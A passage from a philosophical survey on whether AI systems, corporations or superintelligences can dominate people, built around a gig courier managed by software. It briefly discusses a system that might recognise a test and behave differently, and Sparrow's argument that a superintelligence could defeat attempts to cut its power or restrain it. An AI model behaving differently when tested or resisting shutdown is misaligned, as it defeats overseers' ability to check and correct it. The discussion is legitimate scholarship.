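List gives three reasons for expecting Φ to be low in a company. Its departments run largely by themselves. Its board would still function to some extent if a random process took over part of it, because the other directors would adjust. And much of the company's thinking happens inside individual heads, while the connections between people add only moderately to it. He concludes that a company's Φ would not come close to that of a mouse's brain. Under the theory's "exclusion postulate", only the level with the highest Φ in a nested system is conscious.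 That level is presumably the individual brain, so the company would have no consciousness of its own.

Some evidence supports the theory. It offers an explanation of why the cerebellum seems to produce no consciousness although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, and why consciousness fades in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. But the theory remains controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that would do only mechanical arithmetic yet have a very high Φ. List replies that his own argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for consciousness, and that Aaronson's case shows at most that it is not sufficient.

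Other philosophers are more willing to accept group consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, since its information processing is at least as integrated as a small mammal's. List thinks the comparison holds in the everyday sense of "integrated" but not in the sense that Φ measures. He also allows that a company could satisfy a rival account, global workspace theory, on which a system is conscious if it collects information from many sources and makes it available throughout the system. But he questions whether that theory explains experience or only awareness.

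The second premise is therefore plausible but not certain. A defender of the consciousness view could reject it and say that companies dominate because they are conscious. But the warehouse worker does not need a theory of consciousness to complain that her employer can dismiss her at will. If Schwitzgebel turned out to be right about companies as well as countries, she would still have learned nothing about how free she is.

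### Replacing the members

A better reply is that every company acts through conscious people. In the warehouse, somebody disliked the worker's tone and somebody signed her dismissal letter. Semler acknowledges that a corporation's members are conscious, and that those who think a dominator must be conscious may say the members' consciousness gives rise to the group's agency. They can say this even if the group has its own awareness. In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a group may count as aware even though its members' thoughts fully determine what it thinks. On this reply, the corporation argument shows only that the experiences required for domination need not belong to the company.

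To test the reply, imagine that the courier's company replaces its people one at a time with software that follows the same procedures. It replaces the clerk who logs deliveries, then the dispatcher, then the manager who decides on suspensions, and finally the board. So that no shareholder keeps the power in reserve, suppose that the shares belong to other companies that have done the same. The procedures include the unwritten ones. If the manager overlooked a late delivery whenever a courier's child was ill, her replacement does so just as often. (Software that applied only the written rules would change the courier's position, because nobody could make an exception for her.)

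It is hard to say when the company would stop dominating the courier. If it stops when the last conscious member leaves, then the company dominates her as long as it employs one accountant who has never heard of her. If domination fades as the staff leave, then a half-automated company dominates her half as much, even though it can suspend her as easily as before. The most natural answer, that it stops when the last conscious person with a say over her account leaves, amounts to rejecting the first premise of the corporation argument, because it makes the manager and the board her dominators rather than the company.

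The lack of a convincing stopping point in a gradual change does not prove that the empty company dominates the courier. If someone plucks out a man's hairs one by one, he ends up bald even though no single hair makes the difference.

The company at the start and the company at the end would suspend the courier, and relent, in the same circumstances. The two refusals in the drinks-cabinet example also looked alike, but only the friend acting on the drinker's terms would have gone along with a change in those terms. Nothing the courier could say or do differently would reveal a similar difference between the two companies. The later company lacks only its members' experiences, so a defender of the view has to explain how losing them weakens its power over her.

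### If consciousness matters only for responsibility

A defender can make the more modest claim that a dominator must be fit to be held responsible, and that only conscious beings are fit to be held responsible. Consciousness would then matter as a condition of responsibility, and the defender would no longer need to show that wanting requires feeling.

Many writers on artificial moral agency would accept the link between responsibility and consciousness. Semler's examples include Kenneth Himma, who thinks that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" because without sentience they lack autonomy and cannot respond to reasons. Neil Levy denies the link. Madva (2019) explains in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that Levy thinks responsibility requires only that information be available to the systems an agent uses to deliberate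 and act, whether or not the agent feels anything. Madva argues against him. Mărășoiu connects responsibility and consciousness differently. He largely agrees with Smithies about consciousness and thought, but thinks our beliefs must be available to introspection because we are responsible for them.

The fallback view holds that a dominator must be fit to be held responsible, and that responsibility requires consciousness. The deluded king and the six-year-old are also a problem for the first claim, because they seem to dominate people although neither is fit to be held responsible. *Artificial Persons* raises a difficulty for the second claim.

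Howells-Whitaker and Lazar begin from John Rawls's view that, in matters of justice, two moral powers make a person a full and equal member of society. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding, applying and acting from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is roughly an idea of what would make one's own life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, by which they mean here phenomenal experience of any kind.

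The hardest part of their case concerns acting from principles of justice rather than merely complying with them, which seems to require an inner motive. They answer that Rawls included this condition because he was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and would defect once they had the upper hand. A committed citizen would keep to those terms even then, and training might give a system a commitment that lasts in the same way. This might even be easier to check in a machine, because researchers could put the same system through one vote in which it belongs to the majority and another in which it belongs to the minority, which nobody can do with a human subject. The authors admit that a system might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

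For the second power, they imagine an artist devoted to her work who does not care whether she is happy. Rawls's theory allows this as a conception of the good. A system without experiences could likewise devote itself to scientific inquiry, revise its aims and succeed or fail in them. Veit would object that success could not be good *for* such a system. They reply that this objection relies on a disputed theory of welfare, whereas Rawls designed his conception of the person so that citizens who disagree about such theories could share it.

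Other critics might say that the system would not really understand justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare this objection to insisting on champagne when a sparkling wine would do. They imagine systems that have done their share of the work and followed the rules scrupulously, then learn that they will receive none of the proceeds because they feel nothing. They place the burden on the critic to explain what conscious understanding would add to fair cooperation.

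If they are right, something with no experiences could be answerable, since it could change course because an objection was fair. So even someone who thinks a dominator must be fit to be held responsible would have to accept that it might not be conscious. Semler reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Rawls, arguing that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are all possible without consciousness.

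A critic can resist this by distinguishing political standing from blame. Rawls meant his conception of the person for political purposes and included as little as he could about the nature of the mind. The critic can accept this conception and still think that blame makes sense only for someone who could feel guilty. This is probably the best defence of the fallback view, although Levy and Semler would dispute its claim about blame.

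A dominator does not need both moral powers, since plenty of tyrants have had no sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think that no current AI system has either power, or will acquire them unless someone deliberately builds them in. The fallback view may therefore still imply that the fleet system does not dominate the courier. But the reason would be that the system lacks a sense of justice, and this reason would apply equally if the system had feelings.

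### When nobody can tell

It may be impossible to find out whether an AI system is conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote Schwitzgebel's view that no one knows, including the experts, that society will not find out, and that "all is fog". In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that conscious AI systems are a realistic possibility in the near future, but stress how uncertain this is.

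On the view that dominators must be conscious, nobody could then say whether the fleet system dominates the courier. This does not refute the view, because a fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. Other conditions of domination are also hard to establish, such as what a manager would do if she lost her temper, but a tribunal can ask how she treated other couriers and what happened when one of them complained. If Schwitzgebel is right, there is no comparable evidence about whether the system feels anything, so the courier's complaint would fail for lack of proof, however completely the system controlled her work.

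A defender might recommend giving the courier a right of appeal in case the system is conscious. If it is not, the procedure the company has paid for still protects her from errors. This problem seems easier than the one Long and colleagues discuss, which is how to treat AI systems that may have interests of their own. They warn that mistaken concern for such systems and mistaken neglect of them could both do grave harm.

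The two problems are connected, however, because controlling a system may involve shutting it down or retraining it, which might harm it if it is conscious. List thinks that group agents should face especially strict controls and should not have the same rights as individuals, and he cites their lack of consciousness in support. If only conscious things can dominate, and consciousness is enough to give something interests that matter, then every dominator deserves some consideration. But if unconscious things can also dominate, people may be able to restrain some dominators without wronging them.

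Schwitzgebel advises building only systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not. Under the consciousness view, a company with a clearly nonconscious system could assure its couriers that the system did not dominate them, without letting any of them appeal its decisions.

A software update might also have the opposite effect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine a system that has both moral powers and then acquires the dim sentience of a shrimp. They find it wildly disproportionate that such a small change should raise the system from the moral standing of a chair to that of a citizen. On this view, if the fleet system acquired the same dim sentience overnight, it would begin to dominate the courier. A defender can reply that dim sentience is not enough, and that the system would have to be pleased or displeased by what she does. This would at least connect its experiences with her, but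 it would give her no reason to act differently the next morning.

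## The view that a functional will is enough

On the most permissive view of what a dominator must be like, the fleet system dominates the courier if it can suspend her, she has no control over that power, and states that function as beliefs, goals and choices guide how the system uses it. Her freedom does not depend on whether the system is sentient.

### Lovett's requirement

This view builds on Frank Lovett's requirement, in *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), that a dominator be generally able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he requires the same of anyone who is dominated. Since the requirement doesn't include experience or blame, something that nobody could sensibly blame could meet it. So could something that had never felt anything, if beliefs and desires don't require feeling.

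Lovett's requirement supports the permissive view less than it seems to, because it is only a necessary condition. It rules out rivers, but it does not imply that everything with beliefs, desires and enough power is a dominator. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have desires can also accept it unchanged. Defenders of the permissive view must therefore also claim that functional beliefs and desires meet the requirement, and that a dominator's mind needs nothing more.

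Republicans already seem to accept a similar view of organisations. Pettit quotes Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, as granting that a state makes decisions and acts in a coordinated way, and that this is "enough to make the state a will". Neither first tries to establish whether the state has feelings.

Because Lovett's requirement covers victims as well as dominators, the permissive view may seem to imply that the company dominates its own software, which it can retrain whenever it likes. A defender can avoid this by treating dominators and victims differently. Pettit thinks that organisations can dominate, but he is willing to assume that domination matters only when natural persons suffer it. The reason for the difference is that a thing only has to be able to affect someone's choices to dominate them, but it presumably needs something of its own at stake to have a complaint about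 being dominated.

### What it takes to have beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether something has beliefs and desires. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as taking an "intentional stance", which means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour on that basis. The thing passes if this produces many useful predictions. A volcano fails because we can predict its behaviour better using physics, while a commuter passes because it is much easier to predict that she will run for her train from her desire to catch it than from the state of her neurons.

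The fleet system would probably pass too. A courier can predict much of what it does by assuming that it wants parcels delivered quickly and believes the data from the couriers' phones. She could not predict any of this from the numbers stored in its memory.

Dennett's test seems to make agency depend on the observer, which would be awkward for a theory of domination. A worker's freedom should not depend on how good other people are at predicting her boss. List avoids this by treating successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. For him, an intentional agent is something that meets three conditions:

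1. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in the light of those beliefs.

The fleet system could satisfy the first condition with its record that the courier is ten minutes late, and the second with the preference for speed it acquired in training. It satisfies the third when it gives her next parcel to someone else. List thinks animals, robots and companies can all be agents in this sense, because agency does not depend on what a thing is made of.

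Whether current AI models have stable states of this kind is partly an empirical question, and List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) reports evidence on both sides. Critics point out that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, or when the wording changes. This suggests that it has no settled view and is only what Bender and colleagues called a "stochastic parrot" in 2021, producing text that fits its input statistically. On the other side, Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2025 that accurate beliefs would help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models contain representations of places and dates that survive changes in the wording of a prompt. But this is evidence about beliefs, and the permissive view also needs evidence about goals, since a model could represent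 places accurately without having any goals. If a system's goals changed every time someone rephrased a request, the courier could do nothing to stay on its good side, like the cooks of a king whose orders follow no pattern.

### Whether a program can choose

A dominator must be able to interfere at will, and one might object that no program can, because its code determines what it will do. In reply, List argues that something has free will if it is an intentional agent, has different courses of action open to it, and controls which one it takes. This account requires neither consciousness nor any exception to the laws of nature.

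An agent controls what it does, in his sense, when its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention makes the difference if she would have kept her arm down without it and would have raised her arm with it in similar circumstances. Likewise, the fleet system's preference for speed makes the difference to the courier's suspension if the system would not have suspended her without that preference and would suspend her with it in similar cases. If a faulty memory chip caused the suspension, the system did not control it.

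It is harder to see how a deterministic program could have different courses of action open to it. List replies that this depends on the level of description. Many hardware states fit the same description of the fleet system's goals and its beliefs about the courier. If one of these states leads to a suspension and another to a warning, the description leaves both outcomes open, although each hardware state allows only one.

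A croupier's description of a roulette wheel also leaves open where the ball will stop, but the wheel doesn't choose, so openness alone is not enough for choice. List counts open outcomes as choices only when the best explanation of a thing's behaviour treats it as an agent choosing among them, and the best explanation of the wheel's behaviour does not.

He also denies that free choices have to be unpredictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but the order is still up to him. Masters can be predictable too. A manager who always punishes workers who answer back still has them in her power.

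Another objection is that many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time. Dormancy matters even less for domination, since a slave-owner still dominates his slaves while he sleeps.

List thinks that something could have free will without being conscious, though he does not claim that any existing system has it. He also thinks that having free will does not make something morally responsible. The great apes, for example, plausibly have free will but lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. If he is right, defenders of the permissive view can explain what it means for a machine to interfere at will without having to show that the machine feels anything or deserves blame.

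### Sparrow's friendly master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's work to explain what would be wrong with this. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than humans at almost everything, hope to make it friendly, so that it will look after human interests. Sparrow argues that people would be its slaves even if they succeeded. His argument runs roughly as follows:

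1. People are not free if something can interfere with their choices at will, even if it never does.
2. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. So it could interfere with people's choices whenever it wanted to.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wanted but not what it could do.
5. So people would not be free, however friendly it was.

Sparrow takes the second premise from the writers he is criticising and calls it "an article of faith" among them. He considers that a friendly superintelligence might first ask people what they want and then do it. He answers that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens who reject its reasons can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

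The third step assumes that the machine has a will. Sparrow says that it could "eat" people "if it wanted to", and that they would be subject to its "whims", but he does not argue that it would want anything. His definition of superintelligence, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns only how well an intellect performs. A machine that answered every question brilliantly and otherwise did nothing might satisfy it. A superintelligence without a will could still be extremely dangerous, but most republicans would have to class it as a hazard, like a flood, rather than as a master.

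The permissive view can fill this gap. Pettit now describes an agent as a system that can reliably bring about some effect in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of those circumstances. Anything that could defeat every attempt to restrain it would have to do something like this. It would have to notice that engineers were about to cut the power, or that a government was passing a law against it, and find a different answer to each while still pursuing the same end. The second premise therefore comes close to implying a functional will. (It is not true of the machine that only answers questions, which would sit there while someone unplugged it.)

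Neither consciousness nor moral responsibility follows from the second premise in this way. Someone who thinks a dominator must be conscious or morally responsible can accept Sparrow's conclusion only by adding the premise that a superintelligence would be.

### An AI that cannot want to harm people

Some researchers hope to build a superintelligence that would never turn against people. Sparrow thinks people would still not be free if the machine merely never wanted to harm them, because it could harm them if it did want to. For people to be free, its design would have to make that desire impossible. He adds that a machine with such hardwired limits on its desires might not be an agent, and so might not be "genuinely" intelligent. The idea seems to be that an agent forms its own desires, whereas this machine's designers would have decided in advance which desires it could form. If so, the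 machine would be either an agent that dominates people or something less than the intelligence the researchers set out to build.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and they are still agents. He allows that being incapable of a much larger set of desires might undermine agency. But on the usual conception, God cannot have any immoral or irrational desires, and believers do not usually deny that God is an agent.

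It is not clear that decent people are incapable of wanting such things in the sense Sparrow needs. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to give up. If people's inability to torture children is like Luther's, it is a matter of character, but Pettit accepts an inner obstacle as protection only if it is as disabling as a phobia.

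A machine with such an obstacle could still be an agent, because agency is a general ability and the obstacle rules out only some of its uses. A doctor with a phobia of blood may be unable to perform surgery, but he can still decide where to live and whom to marry. Likewise, a machine that could not want to kill anyone might still make many other decisions, and people's freedom would depend on what it could still do to them. If it could not want to harm people, it might still ban mountaineering for their own good. As Luck notes, Pettit treats such paternalism as a clear case of domination. To prevent domination, the designers would have to make the machine incapable of wanting to interfere in ways that people do not control, which is a much broader restriction than making it incapable of malice.

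Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He adds that making its motives permanent would be dangerous, because its idea of what is good for people might come to differ from theirs and nobody could correct it.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck's main argument is that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could prevent it. People would also fail Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom, because they could not look God in the eye without reason for fear or deference. So if a friendly superintelligence would still dominate people, a perfectly good God would too. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does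 not exist.

People who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, will want to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence, so he questions the assumption that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which a superintelligence has made humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxuries by attacking any alien civilisation that might become a rival. If the machine cannot act against human interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second outcome is better, even though the machine dominates humanity in it.

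Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it altogether would deprive the children of intimacy and good care. He concludes only that some domination is permissible, and does not think that adults are like children. In his view, people should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as they can be without removing the power to interfere from an agent that would use it only for the right reasons. If a friendly superintelligence were that kind of agent, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad, but he is not confident that it would be such an agent.

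A republican can accept Luck's judgement about the two futures without giving up much. Usually an atrocity can be prevented without a master, for example by a court that has the power to block a war and whose judges the citizens can remove. Luck's story rules out such a remedy because the citizens have become corrupt. In such an extreme case, domination by the machine may be the lesser evil, particularly since it saves the aliens from domination by humans. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he regards the prospect as a threat.

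Luck and Sparrow disagree about how bad the machine's power would be, but both assume that the machine would dominate people. The comparison with God does not independently support this assumption, because people who believe in God already think that God has a will. They may also think that God loves them, which would not reassure a republican but might matter to someone who thinks that a dominator must be conscious.

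### The thermostat, the chess program and the tiger

The main objection to the permissive view is that it counts too many things as dominators. Suppose a landlord sets the thermostat in a rented flat to sixteen degrees and locks the cover. The thermostat has one state that represents the room's temperature, another that represents the target temperature, and a switch that turns the boiler on when the room is colder than the target. It seems to meet all three of List's conditions for agency. It also stops the tenant from having a warm room, but it would be silly to say that it dominates her.

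List argues that something has free will only if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. The thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation of it is simpler and leaves nothing out. He says much the same about a chess program. It seems to choose, because it scores the legal moves and plays the best one, but one can also describe it as a function from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He would treat an AI system differently if it were too complex for anyone to explain its behaviour this way in practice.

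This reply is less convincing for the chess program than for the thermostat. List notes that specifying f might require the scores, in which case the choosing has not disappeared. Someone playing against the program also has no way to calculate f, so she does much better by assuming that it is trying to win.

The reply also makes too much depend on what people can explain. If engineers learned to explain each of the fleet system's decisions from its code, List's test would imply that the system had no free will, but the courier would be no safer from suspension. List could say that explanations are only evidence of agency and do not create it, but then the three conditions have to exclude the thermostat by themselves, and they do not seem to.

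A tiger raises a different problem, because nobody can explain it as a simple mechanism. Suppose villagers stay away from the well at dusk because a tiger lives nearby. They live in fear, but they do not seem to have a master. List counts animals as intentional agents, so proponents of the permissive view have to explain why the tiger is not a dominator. So do those who think dominators must be conscious, since a tiger presumably has experiences. The responsibility view easily accounts for the case, because a tiger cannot judge that its actions are wrong.

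### Open-ended choice and a grasp of other people's choices

Defenders of the permissive view can answer these cases by requiring more of a dominator than agency. They could require, for example, that its choices be open-ended. Pettit distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only take them. A local council that wants to keep the public safe works out what to do about whatever dangers arise. The life-savers it hires for the beach have a set response to each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp, and only have to recognise which one has occurred. A thermostat has two responses and would be at most a plan-taker.

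The difference matters to people subject to the power. Suppose couriers discover that they can avoid being counted as late by marking parcels as delivered before reaching the door. A fixed rule about late deliveries will keep counting the false times until someone rewrites it. A system that makes plans may start to require photographs, and then to check couriers' locations if they send old ones. Couriers cannot escape this system's power by learning how it works, because it adapts to how they use what they learn.

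In earlier work with Lovett, Pettit held that a will must operate over an open range of circumstances. In his 2026 paper he sets that requirement aside and allows that the life-savers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A defender of the requirement can accept this example, because life-savers with that power could turn someone away for any reason they liked, and so would no longer be following a short list of plans.

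The other requirement is some grasp of what the person in one's power is choosing between, which the postman's guard dog lacked. Suppose a kidnapper connects a chess program to the lock of a cell, so that the door opens only if the prisoner wins. The program keeps her in by playing well, but it represents only the board and would play the same moves if there were no door. It therefore doesn't meet the requirement, though the kidnapper does.

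The fleet system might be like this. If it treats the courier as a number in a route calculation, and suspends her by setting that number to zero, it does not represent her as choosing anything. But if it predicts that she will accept a long trip when refusing would put her account at risk, and sends her a warning for that reason, it represents her options and changes them to change what she does. Engineers could test for this by altering the system's information about how she responds to warnings and checking whether it still sends them, but nobody has a comparable test for whether the system feels anything.

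Pettit's view that dominators must be aware of their power supports a requirement of this sort. He argues that people who do not know they have the means to interfere are not, strictly speaking, able to interfere. He imagines a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him in throwing the customer out. If each wrongly believed that he was alone in his hostility, they would not dominate anyone. They would lack information they could act on, and a machine can have such information without experiencing anything.

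The tiger has some grasp of what its prey can do, since it may cut off a deer's escape, but it probably fails this requirement. It cannot forbid the villagers to hold a market, or let them use the well only if they stop hunting its deer. If it learned to stay away as long as they left out a goat every week, it would come closer to ruling them. A defender may have to admit that such a tiger would dominate the village a little, but the view can survive this because domination comes in degrees.

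### Whether these conditions bring back responsibility

Someone who thinks that dominators must be morally responsible might say that the permissive view is now becoming the same as theirs. List adapts Pettit's three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which concern moral judgement, information and control. Open-ended choice resembles the control condition, and understanding other people's options provides some of the required information.

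But neither requirement involves judging anything to be right or wrong. The fleet system has to represent that the courier would lose her job if she were suspended, but it can do so without representing this as a reason against suspending her. A blackmailer has to understand very well what his victim wants to keep secret, whether or not he ever thinks about morality.

A defender might also require, for instance, that a dominator understand that other people's choices are their own to make. This would exclude even the tiger with the goats. It would also bring back something close to moral responsibility, along with the problem of rulers like the six-year-old king, who may lack this understanding and still have people in their power.

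Perhaps any machine that can make open-ended plans and predict how people will respond can also follow a moral argument. A system trained on human writing might even state the courier's objection better than she could. But List's definition of fitness to be held responsible also requires the system to respond appropriately to its moral judgements. A system could understand that a suspension was unfair and still go ahead with it because its training had rewarded only fast deliveries.

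## The view that the dominator is the people behind the system, or no one

Suppose the fleet system suspends a courier unfairly because its training rewarded only fast deliveries. Some theorists think her complaint is really against the person or company that chose that reward, since software has no will of its own. Others think she may have no dominator, because laws, customs and markets can make a person unfree even when nobody in particular has power over her.

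### Replacing officials with software

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that republicans should welcome software that applies the law without human discretion. Their examples range from automatic fines for running red lights to bail decisions made by algorithms.

Sparks and Jayaram start from a familiar problem with the rule of law, which is that people have to apply the laws. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" has to decide what is reasonable. Pettit accepts such discretion if citizens share equal influence over the laws and can accept the reasons behind them, can contest decisions and have abuses punished, and have good grounds by local standards to trust the official. In his view, someone who fares badly under these conditions has only had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply that the officer still chooses whom to search, so people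 remain exposed to his will, whether it is good or bad. They also doubt that many police forces meet the trust condition.

They give three reasons for thinking that automation would reduce domination:

1. An automated system is not an agent and has neither a will nor intentions, so it cannot dominate anyone.
2. It applies its rules without discretion, so decisions do not vary from one official to the next and people can plan around them.
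3. Nobody's fate depends on its mood or on showing it enough deference.

All three reasons apply to a red-light camera. A driver who stops at the line has nothing to fear from it and gains nothing by trying to please it. The reasons apply less well to the fleet system, which has no fixed rules for couriers to learn. Sparks and Jayaram themselves say that people can anticipate a system's decisions only if it is transparent enough. The courier also has reason to show the system something like deference, by accepting long trips if it records who refuses them. So the case that it does not dominate her rests on its having no will, which Sparks and Jayaram assert without much argument.

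In a footnote about blame, they say that people cannot sensibly resent an automated process, but that this would be false of a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a possibility they consider remote from their present concerns. They do not make the same exception for domination, but it is hard to see how they could avoid it, since their reason for saying that automated systems cannot dominate is that such systems have no will. They could therefore agree with the permissive view about what a dominator needs and still deny that the software they had in mind in 2022 has it.

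### Whose will the software carries out

One objection is that officials could build their own priorities into the software and rule through it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that even this would be an improvement, because the officials would have to settle on general criteria in advance and could not single out particular people. They quote Lovett's remark that people who live under public rules at least know where they stand and need not curry favour with the powerful.

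They accept that many republicans would want more than this. On Pettit's account, a law does not simply transmit the will of the people who wrote it if citizens have proper control over how it is made and applied. Sparks and Jayaram adapt his requirements to software:

1. The people's representatives, or someone to whom they have delegated the task, put the system in place, and citizens choose those representatives by equal votes.
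2. Citizens can contest its decisions.
3. It gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

They give a private bank's lending algorithm as an example of a system that may fail these tests and merely encode the bankers' interests. The courier's company would also fail these tests. She has no vote on how it runs the fleet and no way to appeal its decisions, and she is unlikely to accept speed as its only goal, though she might accept that speed matters.

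Citizens must be able to contest decisions, but an appeal to a human official brings back the discretion that automation was supposed to remove. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the first decision still matters even if someone later reverses it, so it is better to make it without relying on an official's will. They also suggest automating appeals. But an appeal from one program to another gives citizens control only if somebody can correct the second program when it goes wrong. This must be a person whose discretion other people can check, or citizens will end up under software that nobody can correct.

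### The bosses behind the app

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) look at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, drawing on other researchers' studies of drivers and couriers. They say that a person suffers algorithmic domination when an algorithm directly determines at least part of how a dominating power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm can send the worker instructions without anyone interpreting them first. In a note, they explain that they avoid saying the algorithm makes decisions because this would make it sound like an agent.

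Republicans who write about work have criticised managers' power over what workers know, what they do, and how the company assesses and rewards them. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that algorithms increase all these powers. In one study, Uber drivers saw a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip but not the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip was worth taking. Delivery companies change the pay for a job from moment to moment, and can tailor it to a worker's past behaviour, which helps them influence who logs on and when. Algorithms have closed some workers' accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision. A human supervisor could not intervene in such detail, and might have made concessions that an app does not.

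They conclude that the owners and managers dominate the workers. These people share beliefs and intentions about how to run the workforce, so they act as a group agent and use the software as their instrument. Not every republican would agree. Pettit thinks that workers can have considerable control over their work under conditions such as competitive markets or a basic income.

Muldoon and Raekstad support their conclusion by comparing these companies with delivery co-operatives. CoopCycle, a European federation of such co-operatives, has its own software that uses location data to match couriers with orders and estimate delivery times. The members own the business, so they can decide together how fast a delivery should be and what the app should aim for. Muldoon and Raekstad infer that algorithms do not inherently dominate workers, and that whether workers are dominated depends on who controls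 the algorithms.

This comparison is good evidence that algorithms need not dominate the people who work under them, but it doesn't show that an algorithm is never the dominator. Someone who takes the permissive view can say that, even if the software is an agent, the co-operative's members are free from domination because they control it, just as citizens can be free under a government they control.

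In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) extends the argument from apps to AI systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration. Maas argues that the "shapers" of a system, who develop and deploy it, dominate the people it affects. The shapers make the important decisions, the system's opacity makes it hard to hold them to account, and social structures strengthen their position and make it harder for others to challenge them. Maas therefore thinks that making a system easier to explain would not be enough to protect people's freedom.

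But developers and deployers may have very different powers. Suppose a software firm sells a hospital a program that ranks patients for surgery, and keeps no access to it. The firm may have done something wrong, but it has no more power over today's patients than a gunsmith has over the people his customers threaten. But if the firm can change the ranking with an update, it does have power over the patients, even if the hospital's managers deal with every complaint.

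In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), Maas instead argues that because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems and regulation is ineffective, there is domination "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI". This may be shorthand for the power of the people behind the system. If Maas means it literally, the AI is the dominator. Maas follows Pettit's account, on which only agents dominate, so the argument would then also need to show that the AI is an agent.

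### When the operators cannot predict the system

In most of these examples, people at the company know roughly what the software does to workers. The courier's case is harder because nobody at her company can predict the system's choices and nobody reviews them.

Muldoon and Raekstad expect that algorithms may come to need little or no human intervention. They would still regard the bosses as the dominators, because the morally important fact is that the bosses choose to introduce and sustain the system.

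Unpredictability alone does not stop the people behind a system from being dominators. Suppose the company instead suspended one courier a week by lottery, and managers could not predict whose name would come up and never looked at the result. The company would still dominate the couriers, because it would have set up the lottery and could cancel or rig it.

Pettit requires dominators to be aware of their power. The company seems to meet this requirement even though it has never heard of this particular courier, because it knows that everyone with an account is exposed to its system, just as it would know that everyone's name was in the lottery.

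The courier can make a suspension less likely by studying what the fleet system rewards, whereas nothing she does could improve her chances in a fair lottery. Her bosses never chose the pattern she is adapting to, and they may not know what it is. Their decision explains why she is subject to the system, but not why she should take the long trip on Friday.

A plantation owner who puts one slave in charge of the others is still their master, but that slave dominates them too. Similarly, showing that the company dominates the courier would not show that the system doesn't. One would also have to show that the system, unlike the slave in charge, has no will of the relevant kind.

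### The power to switch it off

Whether an off switch keeps the company a dominator depends on what it switches off. If a manager can reverse a single suspension, he has power over the individual courier, and she has reason to stay on good terms with him even if he has never opened her file. But if the company can only shut down the whole system, which would halt every delivery, it has much less power over her individually, because no sensible company would stop trading to punish or spare one courier.

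The power to remove a threat is also different from the power to make one. The firm that supplies electricity to the company's servers could stop the system by cutting the supply, but it does not dominate the couriers. An engineer who installed the system and has since retired does not dominate them either. The company differs because it put the system in charge of the couriers and can also remove it. Its power over them is largely the ability to decide, whenever it likes, what they must work under.

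This explanation fails once the company loses that ability. Muldoon and Raekstad mention Blunt's example of a legislator who sets up a dominating regime run by automata and then dies. They count it as algorithmic domination, though they take no position on whether only agents can dominate. But the dead legislator no longer sustains the regime, so their account of bosses would not explain why the people under his automata are unfree.

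Suppose, similarly, that the courier's company collapses on a Monday night, but it has paid for its servers until the end of the year and nobody left has the password. The system keeps assigning parcels, suspending couriers, and paying them from an account the company set up for it. If only the people behind a system can dominate, the courier no longer has a dominator on Tuesday, although her work has not changed.

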